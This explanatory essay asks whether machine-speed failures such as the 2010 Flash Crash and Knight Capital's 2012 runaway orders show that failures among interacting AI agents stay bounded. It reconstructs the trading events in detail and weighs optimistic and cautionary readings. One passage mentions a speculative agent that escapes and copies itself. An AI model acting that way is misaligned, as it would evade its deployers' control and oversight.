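# Do Flash Crashes and Other Machine-Speed Glitches Show That Emergent Failures Stay Bounded?

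## What is the argument that machine-speed failures stay bounded?

A machine-speed failure is a failure of automated systems that does most of its damage before a person can understand it and act. Most of the familiar examples come from financial markets, where programs decide when to buy and sell and place the orders themselves, sometimes within millionths of a second. Four cases have become standard examples, three from trading and one from computer security.

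Min and Borch (2022) report in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading* that the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010 took about $1 trillion off US share values in less than half an hour, most of it in under five minutes. Prices rebounded after the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the fall had begun, halted trading for five seconds. On August 1, 2012, dormant code at Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, unexpectedly started running, and the firm's systems sent millions of mistaken orders that cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight could not recover from the loss, and a competitor soon bought it.

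Mini flash crashes are sudden plunges and rebounds in the price of a single security, often over in about a second. According to studies Min and Borch cite, US markets have roughly fourteen smaller flash crashes on an average trading day. In July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand.

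The wider system carried on each time. Prices recovered, technicians fixed the machines, or someone took the loss. Some people conclude from this record that failures among AI agents will probably stay limited too, though others cite the same events as warnings. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal with little step-by-step human direction.

### Four ways to describe how a failure ended

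A failure is bounded if its size, spread and duration are limited enough that the wider system survives and resumes working. It has recovered if the price or service returns to about its earlier level, regardless of what individuals lost in the meantime. It is reversed if someone undoes the transactions or actions, for instance by cancelling trades. It is absorbed if the loss stands and a firm, its owners or its customers bear it.

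An invented example shows how a price can recover without the failure being reversed. An investor holds 100 shares priced at $40 and has told her broker to sell if the price drops below $35. A burst of automated selling drives the price to $5 within seconds, and her broker's system sells her shares at $5 each. A minute later the price recovers to $40, but the investor now has $500 in place of shares worth $4,000, and whoever bought from her is $3,500 better off. If the exchange cancels the sale, she gets her shares back and the failure is reversed. Otherwise, she absorbs the loss. The failure is bounded either way, because the market goes on trading.

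Other combinations are possible. The exchange could cancel her sale while the price stays at $20, which is reversal without recovery. Or the price could return within the minute, but too late to save a broker that had lent heavily against the shares, and the broker's collapse could bring down the banks it owed money to. A chart of the share price would show a perfect recovery even though the failure was not bounded.

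Prices largely recovered after the 2010 crash, and the exchanges also reversed the most extreme trades. According to the report that the US futures and stock market regulators published five months later, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, all at prices more than 60 percent away from those at 2:40 pm. A seller who got half the 2:40 price could not have the trade cancelled under that rule and had to absorb the loss.

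### The argument, premise by premise

A short version of the argument comes from a commenter in an online discussion of AI risk, who grants that algorithmic trading illustrates the danger of systems too complicated to manage but adds that people improve their safeguards after each small catastrophe.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related and much more developed case for optimism in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute (no connection to Knight Capital). They think AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that it is transformative in the way electricity and the internet were. They expect its large economic effects to take decades, because firms and institutions have to reorganise before a new technology does much. They also expect safety concerns and regulation to slow adoption further where mistakes could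 do serious harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about accidents rests mainly on engineering practice. They think people can keep AI under control without approving every action, since requiring approval each time would lose most of the benefit of automation. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state that its designers chose in advance. Circuit breakers stop operations automatically when some measure crosses a preset limit. Designers can also make actions reversible, so that people can undo what a system has done. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they point out that engineers build narrow automated tools for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole. They expect market forces to push companies toward this sort of control, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying, and regulation to fill the gaps.

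They acknowledge exceptions. Companies might race each other and neglect safety. A deployer might be so large that its failure does widespread damage, and their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and causes catastrophic data loss. An agent belonging to an obscure deployer might also escape and copy itself, which they treat as a speculative risk of misalignment (AI acting against the intent of its developer or user). They leave out military AI. The consumer-device example is a problem for any argument from past recoveries, because so little would remain unaffected and able to help with the recovery.

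When Narayanan and Kapoor bring up the Flash Crash, it is as an example of regulation catching up with automation: the crash led to new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers. They do not offer it there as evidence that failures stay small. Neither they nor the forum commenter set out the whole route from past failures to AI agents, so the version below is a reconstruction:

1. Fast automated systems have interacted at scale for decades.
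2. Their failures were severe but limited.
3. The limits came from features that will persist.
4. AI agents will resemble these systems in the relevant respects.

Conclusion: failures that emerge from the interaction of AI agents will probably stay limited.

The claim about decades of interaction is the easiest to grant. *Impersonal efficiency and dangers of a fully automated securities exchange*, a paper for a UK government review, covers four decades of market automation. The scale is also clear. Min and Borch count thirteen national stock exchanges and more than 40 other trading venues in the US, and during the 2010 crash more than 15,000 traders were active in the single futures contract at its centre. But automation was much slower for a long stretch of those four decades, so the record of machines reacting to each other in microseconds is shorter. How much that record can support also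 depends on whether the known failures are a biased sample.

"Severe but limited" can describe very different outcomes. Knight's failure did limited harm to the market but was fatal to the firm. To test this premise, we can ask what harm remained after the recoveries, which automated failures were never reversed, and how much worse the same failures could have been. The last question matters because the price chart can look the same whether a solid barrier stopped the failure or it stopped by luck.

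The argument probably depends most on the premise that the limits will persist. Automatic pauses, officials with the authority to cancel trades, owners with money to cover a loss, or traders ready to buy once prices became absurdly low could have limited these failures. Some of these would carry over to new systems better than others. An automatic pause can be added to a new system as long as someone has the power to install it, but a person who steps in needs time, and a faster system leaves less of it. Judging the premise therefore requires knowing whether automatic safeguards or people stopped these failures, and whether the rules that regulators write after each failure keep the next one small.

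The claim that AI agents will resemble trading systems has the least direct evidence. An exchange has an operator who can halt trading, and its members have agreed to rules about cancelled trades. AI agents with many owners, interacting across the internet, may have no such operator. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from a 2026 workshop, describes current governance and risk-management frameworks as not equipped for the system-level risks these agents bring. The premise therefore depends on whether networks of AI agents have the safeguards that made the earlier failures recoverable.

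Accepting all four premises is not enough to conclude that failures stay limited. A run of recoveries is good evidence about the typical failure, but "stay limited" is partly a claim about the worst one. *AI as Normal Technology* can't supply the missing evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to put probabilities on others. The remaining question is how much a run of recoveries can show about the worst case.

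### The same cases as warnings

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, use the 2010 crash to illustrate a feedback loop, in which a system's output becomes part of its input and amplifies what the system was already doing. Trading volume during the crash was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before. They accept later research which found that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. They worry that competition pushes firms toward automated agents that act much faster than the people overseeing them, who then have less chance to react when something goes wrong. More fast-moving AI agents would then mean more episodes of this sort.

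But Hammond and colleagues also cite the 2010 trading halt as a precedent for a remedy. They suggest that regulators could require pauses between interacting systems, or a return to earlier strategies when behaviour crosses some threshold. They therefore largely agree with Narayanan and Kapoor on the value of circuit breakers. The disagreement is about whether anyone will build an equivalent for AI agents before it is needed, and whether it would work.

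Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* illustrates the warning with a fictional scenario set in July 2028. A minor bug knocks out a major internet provider. Its customers' AI agents automatically rent servers from other cloud firms, whose own agents mistake the flood of requests for a cyberattack and shut customers out. Companies switch to their own machines, electricity demand jumps, and agents at the power utilities impose rolling blackouts. Hundreds of people die before a shutdown of all markets and an enormous effort by IT staff restore some order. After the initial bug, each agent does roughly what its owner set it up to do. The essay compares this to a flash crash that could spread through all the world's networked systems.

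Even that disaster is bounded in a loose sense, since it lasts for days but people end it and normal life resumes. Anyone who claims that failures stay bounded therefore needs to say how large a loss still counts as limited. The real crash raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites it as a precedent for interacting AI systems producing "catastrophic results", while an optimist would cite the same fifteen minutes as proof of how quickly markets recover.

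### Interaction failures and single faults

An emergent failure comes from the interaction of many systems, each of which may be working as designed. Only some of the standard cases fit this definition. The 2010 crash does, because in the official account one very large automated sell order set off a feedback loop of selling among other firms' programs. Some mini flash crashes also fit, but others may involve only a single outsized or mistaken order. The Knight and CrowdStrike failures each came from a single fault, old code at Knight and a bad update at CrowdStrike, which automation spread faster than anyone could respond.

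This leaves much less evidence for the conclusion. The 2010 crash and some of the mini flash crashes bear directly on whether emergent failures stay limited. Knight's 45-minute failure mostly shows how a firm and a market cope with one broken program. The two kinds of failure overlap somewhat, though. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Knight's orders changed the prices other traders got, some for the worse and some for the better. The 2010 crash also involved an ordinary malfunction, in which the New York Stock Exchange's computers ran seconds late.

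Single faults also matter for AI agents, but for a different reason. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar underlying models, in which case a flaw in one model would appear at once in every agent built on it. That would resemble the CrowdStrike update more than the Flash Crash, so the recovery of share prices in 2010 is very weak evidence that such a failure would stay bounded.

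In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow drew on the near-meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to develop the best-known theory of why interaction failures happen. He named two properties that make a system prone to them. Interactive complexity means that components affect each other in unplanned sequences that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Tight coupling means that one component's output feeds straight into the next with little slack, so people have hardly any time or room to intervene. Perrow expected systems with both properties to have serious accidents sooner or later even if nobody made a mistake, and he thought that extra safety devices often add to the complexity.

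Min and Borch find both properties in automated markets. Trading programs constantly monitor and respond to each other's orders, and programs that trade on price differences between exchanges spread a price change from one exchange to the next within moments. The 2010 crash also supports Perrow's suspicion of safety devices. Many firms had set their programs to stop trading if market data looked unreliable, which was a sensible precaution for each firm. When late data from New York triggered it, the market lost buyers just as it needed them. Perrow's theory gives a reason to expect more accidents of this kind, but it does not predict their size. It is consistent with a steady run of small crashes and an occasional large one, and also with something much worse than 2010.

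## What happened in the 2010 Flash Crash, and what ended it?

The crash started in a futures market run from Chicago and spread to US shares. It centred on the E-mini S&P 500 future, a contract that lets people bet on the level of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, and the two sides settle in cash rather than shares (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017, *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market*). With the index at around 1,100, each contract stood for about $55,000 of shares. A fund that owns shares and fears a fall can sell E-minis and keep the shares. If the index then drops 10 points, the fund gains $500 on each contract, which offsets some of its loss on the shares.

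Buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment, so market makers stand ready to trade with either. A market maker offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. High-frequency traders do something similar with very fast computers, trading enormous volumes but holding what they buy only briefly. Nobody in the E-mini market had a duty to keep making offers. A market is liquid if people can buy or sell a lot in it without moving the price much. On May 6, liquidity disappeared twice, first in the E-mini and then in individual shares.

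### From the sell order to the pause

Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, reconstructed the day's events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Markets were already nervous that day because of fears that Greece would default on its debts. By 2:30 pm Eastern time, the Dow Jones index of thirty large companies was down about 2.5 percent. Standing offers to buy E-minis had also fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion, so a large seller would find fewer buyers than usual.

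At 2:32 a mutual fund group, which officials identified to reporters as Waddell & Reed, began to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion to protect its shareholdings. Traders had run two sell programs of that size or larger in the previous twelve months, one of them for the same fund group. That earlier program combined orders entered by hand with algorithms that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the group used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in about 20 minutes.

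That instruction is flawed because volume can rise without any new buyers. Suppose people trade 20,000 contracts in one minute, so the algorithm sells 1,800 in the next. Fast traders buy them and pass them back and forth, which raises volume to 40,000. The algorithm then sells 3,600, although nobody has yet bought the first 1,800 to keep.

Something like this happened on May 6. High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers, and they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of these, while trading nearly 140,000 contracts in all. The algorithm sold faster as volume rose, and the price fell about 3 percent in four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheaper E-minis and sold the equivalent shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This eased the pressure on futures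 a little but moved the selling into shares, and SPY fell about 3 percent too.

In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading in the E-mini, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The staff call this rapid buying and reselling a "hot-potato" effect. Standing offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds.

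*Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) gives a close account of the final second. Duffy, the executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, told a congressional subcommittee that the E-mini was trading just under 1,070 when several sellers pushed it down to 1,062. That set off a stop order, an instruction to sell once the price reaches a chosen level. The order, for 150 contracts, took the price to 1,058.25 and set off another for 150, which took it to 1,056. The two orders, together worth roughly $16 million, moved the price six points in a market where people traded 5.7 million contracts that day.

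The exchange had a safeguard against this sort of chain reaction. If carrying out stop orders would push the E-mini more than six points, the exchange's computers stop matching buyers with sellers for five seconds. Traders can still submit, change or cancel orders during the pause, and trading restarts with an auction that sets an opening price. The safeguard had already paused the E-mini several times during the financial crisis of autumn 2008, according to *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the regulators' staff published twelve days after the crash.

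The pause began at 2:45:28 and lasted five seconds. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, barely above the low, and within about three minutes the price had climbed more than 40 points, to 1,097.

By 2:45 the algorithm executing the big sell order had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts, and it kept selling until about 2:51, while prices rose rapidly. It therefore sold more contracts per minute during the rebound than during the fall. The order may well have started the crash, but prices rebounded because far more people were now willing to buy, not because the seller stopped.

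### Why individual shares kept falling

Shares did not recover as soon as the futures contract rebounded. According to a table in the preliminary report, all thirty Dow companies reached their lowest share prices after the pause in Chicago had begun, most of them within 90 seconds. Procter & Gamble, a household-goods company whose shares are normally very easy to trade, reached its low at 2:47:15, about 36 percent below its price at 2:40.

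By then many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy had stopped. Their systems were set to pause automatically when prices moved too far, so that traders and risk managers could assess the situation before continuing. The firms told the regulators' staff that they then had to work out whether the prices were real or a data error, how much they had already lost, and whether their systems could handle the traffic. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, because so many kinds of security had fallen at once.

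Many firms then offered to buy less or at lower prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, so their staff could keep up with only some of the securities. Other firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves began sending most of those orders to the exchanges, where the orders competed for the few buyers left. Falling prices also triggered small investors' stop-loss orders, which added to the selling.

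Differences between exchanges may have made this worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share that moved too quickly, but the same share could still be traded at normal speed on other exchanges. Duffy argued that orders moved to exchanges with fewer buyers and deepened some of the falls. In their preliminary report, the regulators' staff recorded both this view and the opposite one, that New York's pauses gave buyers time to arrive and absorb some of the selling. They did not decide between the two views in that report.

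The absurd prices came from stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that nobody expects to trade at. Share market makers had to display both a buying price and a selling price, and a firm that did not want to trade could meet the requirement by, for instance, offering to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000. Once the serious offers had gone, the stub quotes were the best ones left, and an order to sell at whatever price was available went through at a cent. The SEC described one share that opened above $40, traded at a penny and closed above $40 again.

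These cases were a small part of the day's trading. More than 98 percent of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10 percent of their 2:40 price. But about 200 securities lost almost all their value at their lowest point. Exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of securities but trade like a single share, were affected most. They made up about 70 percent of the securities that fell far enough for exchanges to cancel trades.

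The regulators' staff attribute the recovery from this phase to firms having time to react and to check their data and systems, after which buyers and sellers came back. The rebound in the futures contract probably helped, since it was hard to reconcile with the catastrophe some traders had feared. By about 3:00, an hour before the market closed, most securities were again trading at sensible prices. The market-wide circuit breakers, which would have paused trading automatically, did not trigger because they needed a 20 percent fall in the Dow at that time of day, as Duffy pointed out, and the Dow's fall stopped just short of 10 percent.

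### The decision to cancel trades

After the close, the exchanges met with FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, and agreed on the 60 percent cut-off for cancelling trades made between 2:40 and 3:00. Their rules already allowed them to cancel "clearly erroneous" trades, but people chose the 60 percent figure that evening, knowing which trades it would cover. Many firms later complained to the regulators' staff about the figure and the secrecy of the process.

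The figures in the preliminary report clearly support cancelling the worst trades. Investors sold about 3.6 million shares at least 90 percent below the 2:40 price and received about $558,000 in total, or roughly 16 cents a share.

The possibility of cancellation also gave firms a reason to stay out of the market while prices were falling. Suppose a share was worth $40 at 2:40. A trader buys it for $10 during the panic and sells it a minute later for $30, apparently making $20. Under the 60 percent rule, the exchange cancels the purchase, because $10 is 75 percent below the 2:40 price, but lets the sale stand. The trader has now sold a share he doesn't own and has to buy one for $40 to deliver it, so he loses $10. He could not have calculated this risk at the time, because nobody had yet chosen the threshold. The regulators' staff found that firms considered the risk of cancelled trades when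 deciding whether to return. The power to cancel trades can therefore delay a recovery in prices if nobody knows in advance how officials will use it.

According to Duffy, no trader on the futures exchange reported an erroneous trade and the exchange cancelled no trades, so everyone who sold E-minis near the bottom kept the price they got.

### The dispute over causes

The 2010 rebound is good evidence about the next crash if something in the market reliably produces rebounds, but much weaker evidence if it depended on who happened to be willing to buy that afternoon. The main studies of the crash support different conclusions about which was the case.

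The regulators' staff studied trading records, order data and interviews, and they blame the fund group's order and the way other firms' programs reacted to it. In May they had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, and they did not think late market data was the main cause. On their account, the pause was the only part of the recovery that anyone had designed, and the buyers came back by choice.

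Kirilenko and colleagues had unusually good data on the E-mini, covering every completed trade from May 3 to May 6, with codes identifying the accounts on both sides. They used the three calmer days to pick out accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any one time. They classed the 16 busiest as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers, then checked whether these accounts behaved differently when prices collapsed.

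The most important result is that the High Frequency Traders and Market Makers together could have absorbed only a small part of a 75,000-contract order. On each of the four days, the High Frequency Traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts net, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. In the minutes before the low, long-term investors were trying to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. A third group of traders bought most of the excess. They could take bigger positions, probably because many were selling shares at the same time.

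Kirilenko and colleagues also tested, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices. The relationship changed for the Market Makers during the fall, but the study found no significant change for the High Frequency Traders. This is some evidence against the idea that the fastest traders panicked, though the test could have missed a change. The High Frequency Traders could still have made the crash worse without causing it, because, according to an earlier version of the study, they competed with slower traders for the same scarce buyers.

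Kirilenko and colleagues draw on a theory in which standing ready to trade all the time costs money, so intermediaries keep too little capacity for a rare flood of orders. When the flood comes, the price has to fall far enough to make it worthwhile for somebody else to step in. The market corrects itself in the sense that low prices attract buyers, but the theory doesn't determine how far the price must fall first, and the recovery depends on buyers who have money and believe that the price is wrong. The study also isn't fully independent support for the official account, because the regulators' staff based part of their explanation of the E-mini on an early version of it.

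In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets and argue that arbitrage between them broke down. A seller in one market normally benefits from buyers in all the others, because arbitrageurs buy from the seller and sell in those other markets. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the local buyers, and a large order becomes extremely expensive. They studied the large seller's own trades, and an earlier version of their paper argued that the usual relationship between the E-mini and SPY may have failed during both the crash and the recovery. They call their evidence suggestive.

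Their argument is hard to reconcile with the official account, in which arbitrageurs kept trading and spread the selling from futures to shares. Both could be partly right, because the regulators' staff think prices may have moved too fast in the last seconds before the pause for arbitrageurs to supply enough buying. If arbitrage did fail, the wider market may have had plenty of willing buyers whom the seller could not reach, and the recovery depended on restoring the connection between them. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, a plain-language article by one of the two researchers, compares the breakdown to the faint first waves of an earthquake and argues that markets should be monitored for it.

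In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places large orders that he means to cancel before anyone can accept them, so that other traders expect more selling or buying than there is. The authorities alleged that Sarao's fake sell orders had also helped to unbalance the market on May 6. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud.

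His plea shows that he manipulated the market, but not how much of the crash he caused. The authorities themselves say he had switched off his spoofing program a few minutes before the market hit bottom. The data that Kirilenko and colleagues used can't show how much his spoofing contributed, because it covers only completed trades, and spoofing orders are meant never to be completed. If fake orders did cause much of the fall, the rebound is less impressive, because a market recovers more easily from fake selling pressure than from real selling. But the fund group's 75,000 contracts were real, and buyers eventually took all of them.

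### How much credit the pause deserves

The best evidence that the automatic pause stopped the fall is a comparison Duffy gave Congress. The E-mini and the equivalent share prices had fallen almost together until 2:45:28. The E-mini then stopped falling, while shares, which had no equivalent pause across all exchanges, kept falling. Duffy had an obvious interest in praising his own exchange's software, and the two markets differed in other ways. The E-mini traded on a single exchange, while shares traded on many, some of which displayed stub quotes. Still, the timing fits, and a five-second pause was plausibly long enough for other firms' programs to place buy orders.

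Duffy told Congress that in the last second before the pause took effect, several firms had already begun buying at 1,056 and the price had started to rise. The fall might therefore have ended there anyway. But two stop orders had just moved the price six points, and another might have overwhelmed those buyers. The pause probably broke a chain of automatic selling and gave buyers time to arrive, but did not itself raise the price, since trading reopened less than a point above the low.

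The recovery itself was mostly due to buyers. In the futures market, they bought roughly 40,000 more contracts from the same seller while the price was rising. In the stock market, they returned only after people were satisfied that the data was sound, which took minutes, and no rule required them to make serious offers to buy. Trades were cancelled after the close, when prices had already recovered, so the cancellations did not help end the crash. They spared thousands of investors the worst losses, but uncertainty about them may have kept some buyers away while prices were still falling.

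## What stopped Knight Capital's runaway orders, and who bore the loss?

Knight's runaway orders came from its own software, and its staff had to find the fault and stop it, whereas the selling in the 2010 flash crash came from many firms and ended when enough buyers returned. Knight handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is the most detailed account of what went wrong. Knight accepted this order, which settled the SEC's case against it, without admitting or denying the findings.

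### How 212 orders became four million trades

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. An order to buy 1,000 shares, for example, might go out as ten orders for 100 shares each. The program had to keep count of the shares it had bought so that it would stop once the customer's order was filled.

An old function in SMARS, called Power Peg, originally had a counter of this kind. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would keep sending orders if switched on, no matter how many shares it had already traded, but nothing switched it on for seven years.

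In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the August 1 start of a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated it. On a server with the new code, "yes" meant that the order belonged to the new program, but a server with the old code would still run Power Peg.

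A technician copied the new code to only seven of SMARS's eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. On August 1, those seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but this information never reached SMARS.

In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. It was short about $3.15 billion in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. According to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), the orders pushed up the prices of many stocks, and Knight appears to have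 lost its money when it resold the overpriced shares at lower prices.

### Why stopping the orders took 45 minutes

The first warnings were 97 automatic emails that Knight's computers began sending staff at 8:01 that morning. The emails mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

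Senior staff then saw large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to SMARS, the software that sent orders, so SMARS kept trading. The monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when volume was high. The account also held positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the new ones were coming from.

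The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, because the dangerous code was in the older version. Undoing the latest change is still a reasonable first response to faulty software.

A kill switch, which stops all of one participant's automated activity at once, would have let Knight stop the orders before looking for the cause. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved strangely and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, although a rule in force since the previous year required brokers to control such risks. Yet one of Knight's trading groups already had automatic shutdowns for some of its strategies, so the firm knew how to build them.

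Knight had a smaller failure ten months earlier, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible but did not ask whether its other systems needed better controls. This is evidence against the hopeful view that people improve their safeguards after each small catastrophe, since Knight improved one safeguard and then lost about sixty times as much through a different system.

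The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said that circuit breakers introduced after the 2010 crash had halted some of the affected stocks and helped limit the damage, in a statement quoted in a law firm's news note, CMS's *SEC* (2012). But a halt in one stock did not disconnect Knight, which could go on trading the others. Knight's staff made the failure worse before they ended it themselves.

### Who paid

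The exchanges reversed very little of the trading. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in six, according to City AM's *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, a tiny company whose shares rose from $3.50 at the previous day's close to $14.76.

Schapiro refused to go beyond the existing cancellation rules. Financial Planning's *Schapiro* quotes her as saying "there was not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes. After 2010, regulators had set in advance how far a price had to stray before exchanges would cancel a trade, so other firms could judge which of their trades with Knight would stand. Nobody could do that during the 2010 crash. The same rules left Knight with almost all of its unwanted positions.

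The firms on the other side of those trades appear to have been paid in full. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-Q* (2012), a quarterly report to investors, said that the mistaken orders had not harmed the firm's clients and that it remained in good standing with the main US clearing houses. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and has to complete the trade if one of them can't pay. This is Knight's own account, but a missed payment to a clearing house would have been hard to hide.

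Knight also said its brokerage subsidiaries had met their minimum capital requirements at all times. The SEC later wrote of "significant net capital problems", though it did not charge Knight with breaking the capital rule. Knight may have come close to the minimum without falling below it.

Some losses fell on outsiders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume. Someone who bought one of these stocks at the wrong moment could have overpaid by that much, and that loss would not have appeared in Knight's accounts.

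Knight's shareholders bore most of the cost. According to the New York Times article, the share price fell 32 percent on Wednesday, the day of the failure, and 63 percent on Thursday, to $2.58. With about 98 million shares outstanding, this cut the firm's market value by roughly $750 million, considerably more than the trading loss. Investors were presumably also pricing in the customers Knight was losing and the chance that it would not survive.

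That chance was real even though Knight still had more assets than debts. At the end of June it had about $1.5 billion of equity (assets minus debts). About $433 million of that was goodwill and other intangible assets, which are hard to turn into cash in a crisis. The remaining equity, roughly $1.06 billion, was more than twice the eventual loss of $460 million. But Knight had only $365 million in cash, and it depended on short-term funding. In a notice to shareholders, Knight Capital Group (2012) said that funding for its daily operations might disappear, and that it had to complete a rescue before markets opened on Monday, August 6.

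Six investment and trading firms provided $400 million that Monday in return for preferred shares. They could convert these into ordinary shares at $1.50 each, which would give them about 73 percent of the company, according to Knight Capital Group's *Form 8-K* (2012). The existing shareholders would keep about 27 percent. They did not get a vote because Knight used an exception in the stock exchange's rules for companies whose survival is at risk. The investors also insisted on a shorter waiting period before converting, so the exchange agreed to file a change to its own rules the same day.

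The rescue money restored some confidence. Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue* (2012) reported that two large brokerages had started sending orders to Knight again. In July 2013 Knight merged with Getco, a competing trading firm that had taken part in the rescue, and stopped being an independent company.

### Why the loss did not spread

The S&P 500 ended August 1 down only 0.3 percent, Daily Maverick reported. One reason Knight's loss stayed manageable is that its unwanted purchases and sales were nearly equal. If the whole market had fallen 5 percent before Knight closed its positions, Knight would have lost $175 million on the shares it owned and gained about $158 million on the shares it had sold. If all $6.65 billion had been purchases, it would have lost more than $330 million on top of its other losses. The SEC describes no control that kept the two sides in balance.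 The balance was probably an accident of which customer orders activated the old code.

Knight also told clients to send their orders to rival firms, and the market kept working without one of its largest market makers. That would have been much harder if the rivals had been running the same faulty code.

Min and Borch are more worried about failures like Knight's, because one firm's mistaken orders can set off reactions at many others. Knight's orders did move prices on August 1, so they could have set off such reactions, but the small change in the index suggests that any wider reaction was weak. Knight is only one case, though, and the 2010 crash shows that a single large order can set off a much bigger reaction when buyers are scarce.

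### Does a firm's ruin contain its errors?

An optimist could conclude from Knight that careless firms pay for their mistakes with their own money, and that once the money runs out they fail and can do no more harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute supports part of this with examples from self-driving cars. Uber had a poor safety record and had to sell its self-driving unit. Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause these failures, and they expect similar pressure on companies that use AI.

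Such pressure may well make future accidents rarer, but it does not stop an accident in progress. Knight's staff stopped its orders, and the firm nearly collapsed afterwards. A firm's ruin can at most limit who pays, and only if several conditions hold.

The loss has to fall on the firm that made the mistake. This condition mostly holds in share trading, where each trade is a binding contract at a stated price, as long as officials refuse to cancel large numbers of trades. It holds less well elsewhere, and a company can't go bankrupt from harm that nobody makes it pay for. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast self-driving cars with social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a particular product and where they think market forces have arguably not been enough.

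The firm's capital also has to be larger than the loss. Knight lost about 7 percent of the value of its unwanted positions. If those positions had been three times as large, at $19.95 billion, Knight would have lost $1.38 billion at the same rate, ignoring tax. But larger positions are harder to sell without moving the price, so the table also shows a loss of 10 percent.

| | Actual | Three times as large, same loss rate | Three times as large, 10 percent loss |
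|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted positions | $6.65 billion | $19.95 billion | $19.95 billion |
| Loss | $0.46 billion | $1.38 billion | $2.00 billion |
| Equity before the loss, without intangibles | $1.06 billion | $1.06 billion | $1.06 billion |
| Equity after the loss, without intangibles | $0.60 billion | −$0.32 billion | −$0.93 billion |

In either of the larger cases, Knight could not have paid everyone unless someone bought its remaining business for enough to fill the gap. Otherwise, the shortfall would have fallen on its lenders, on firms waiting for payment or on the clearing houses. The clearing houses hold collateral from their members against such losses, so the damage might have stopped there, but other firms' money could have paid for Knight's mistake. If the loss had grown at a steady rate, it would have used up the $1.06 billion in about an hour and three quarters, an hour longer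 than the staff took to stop the orders.

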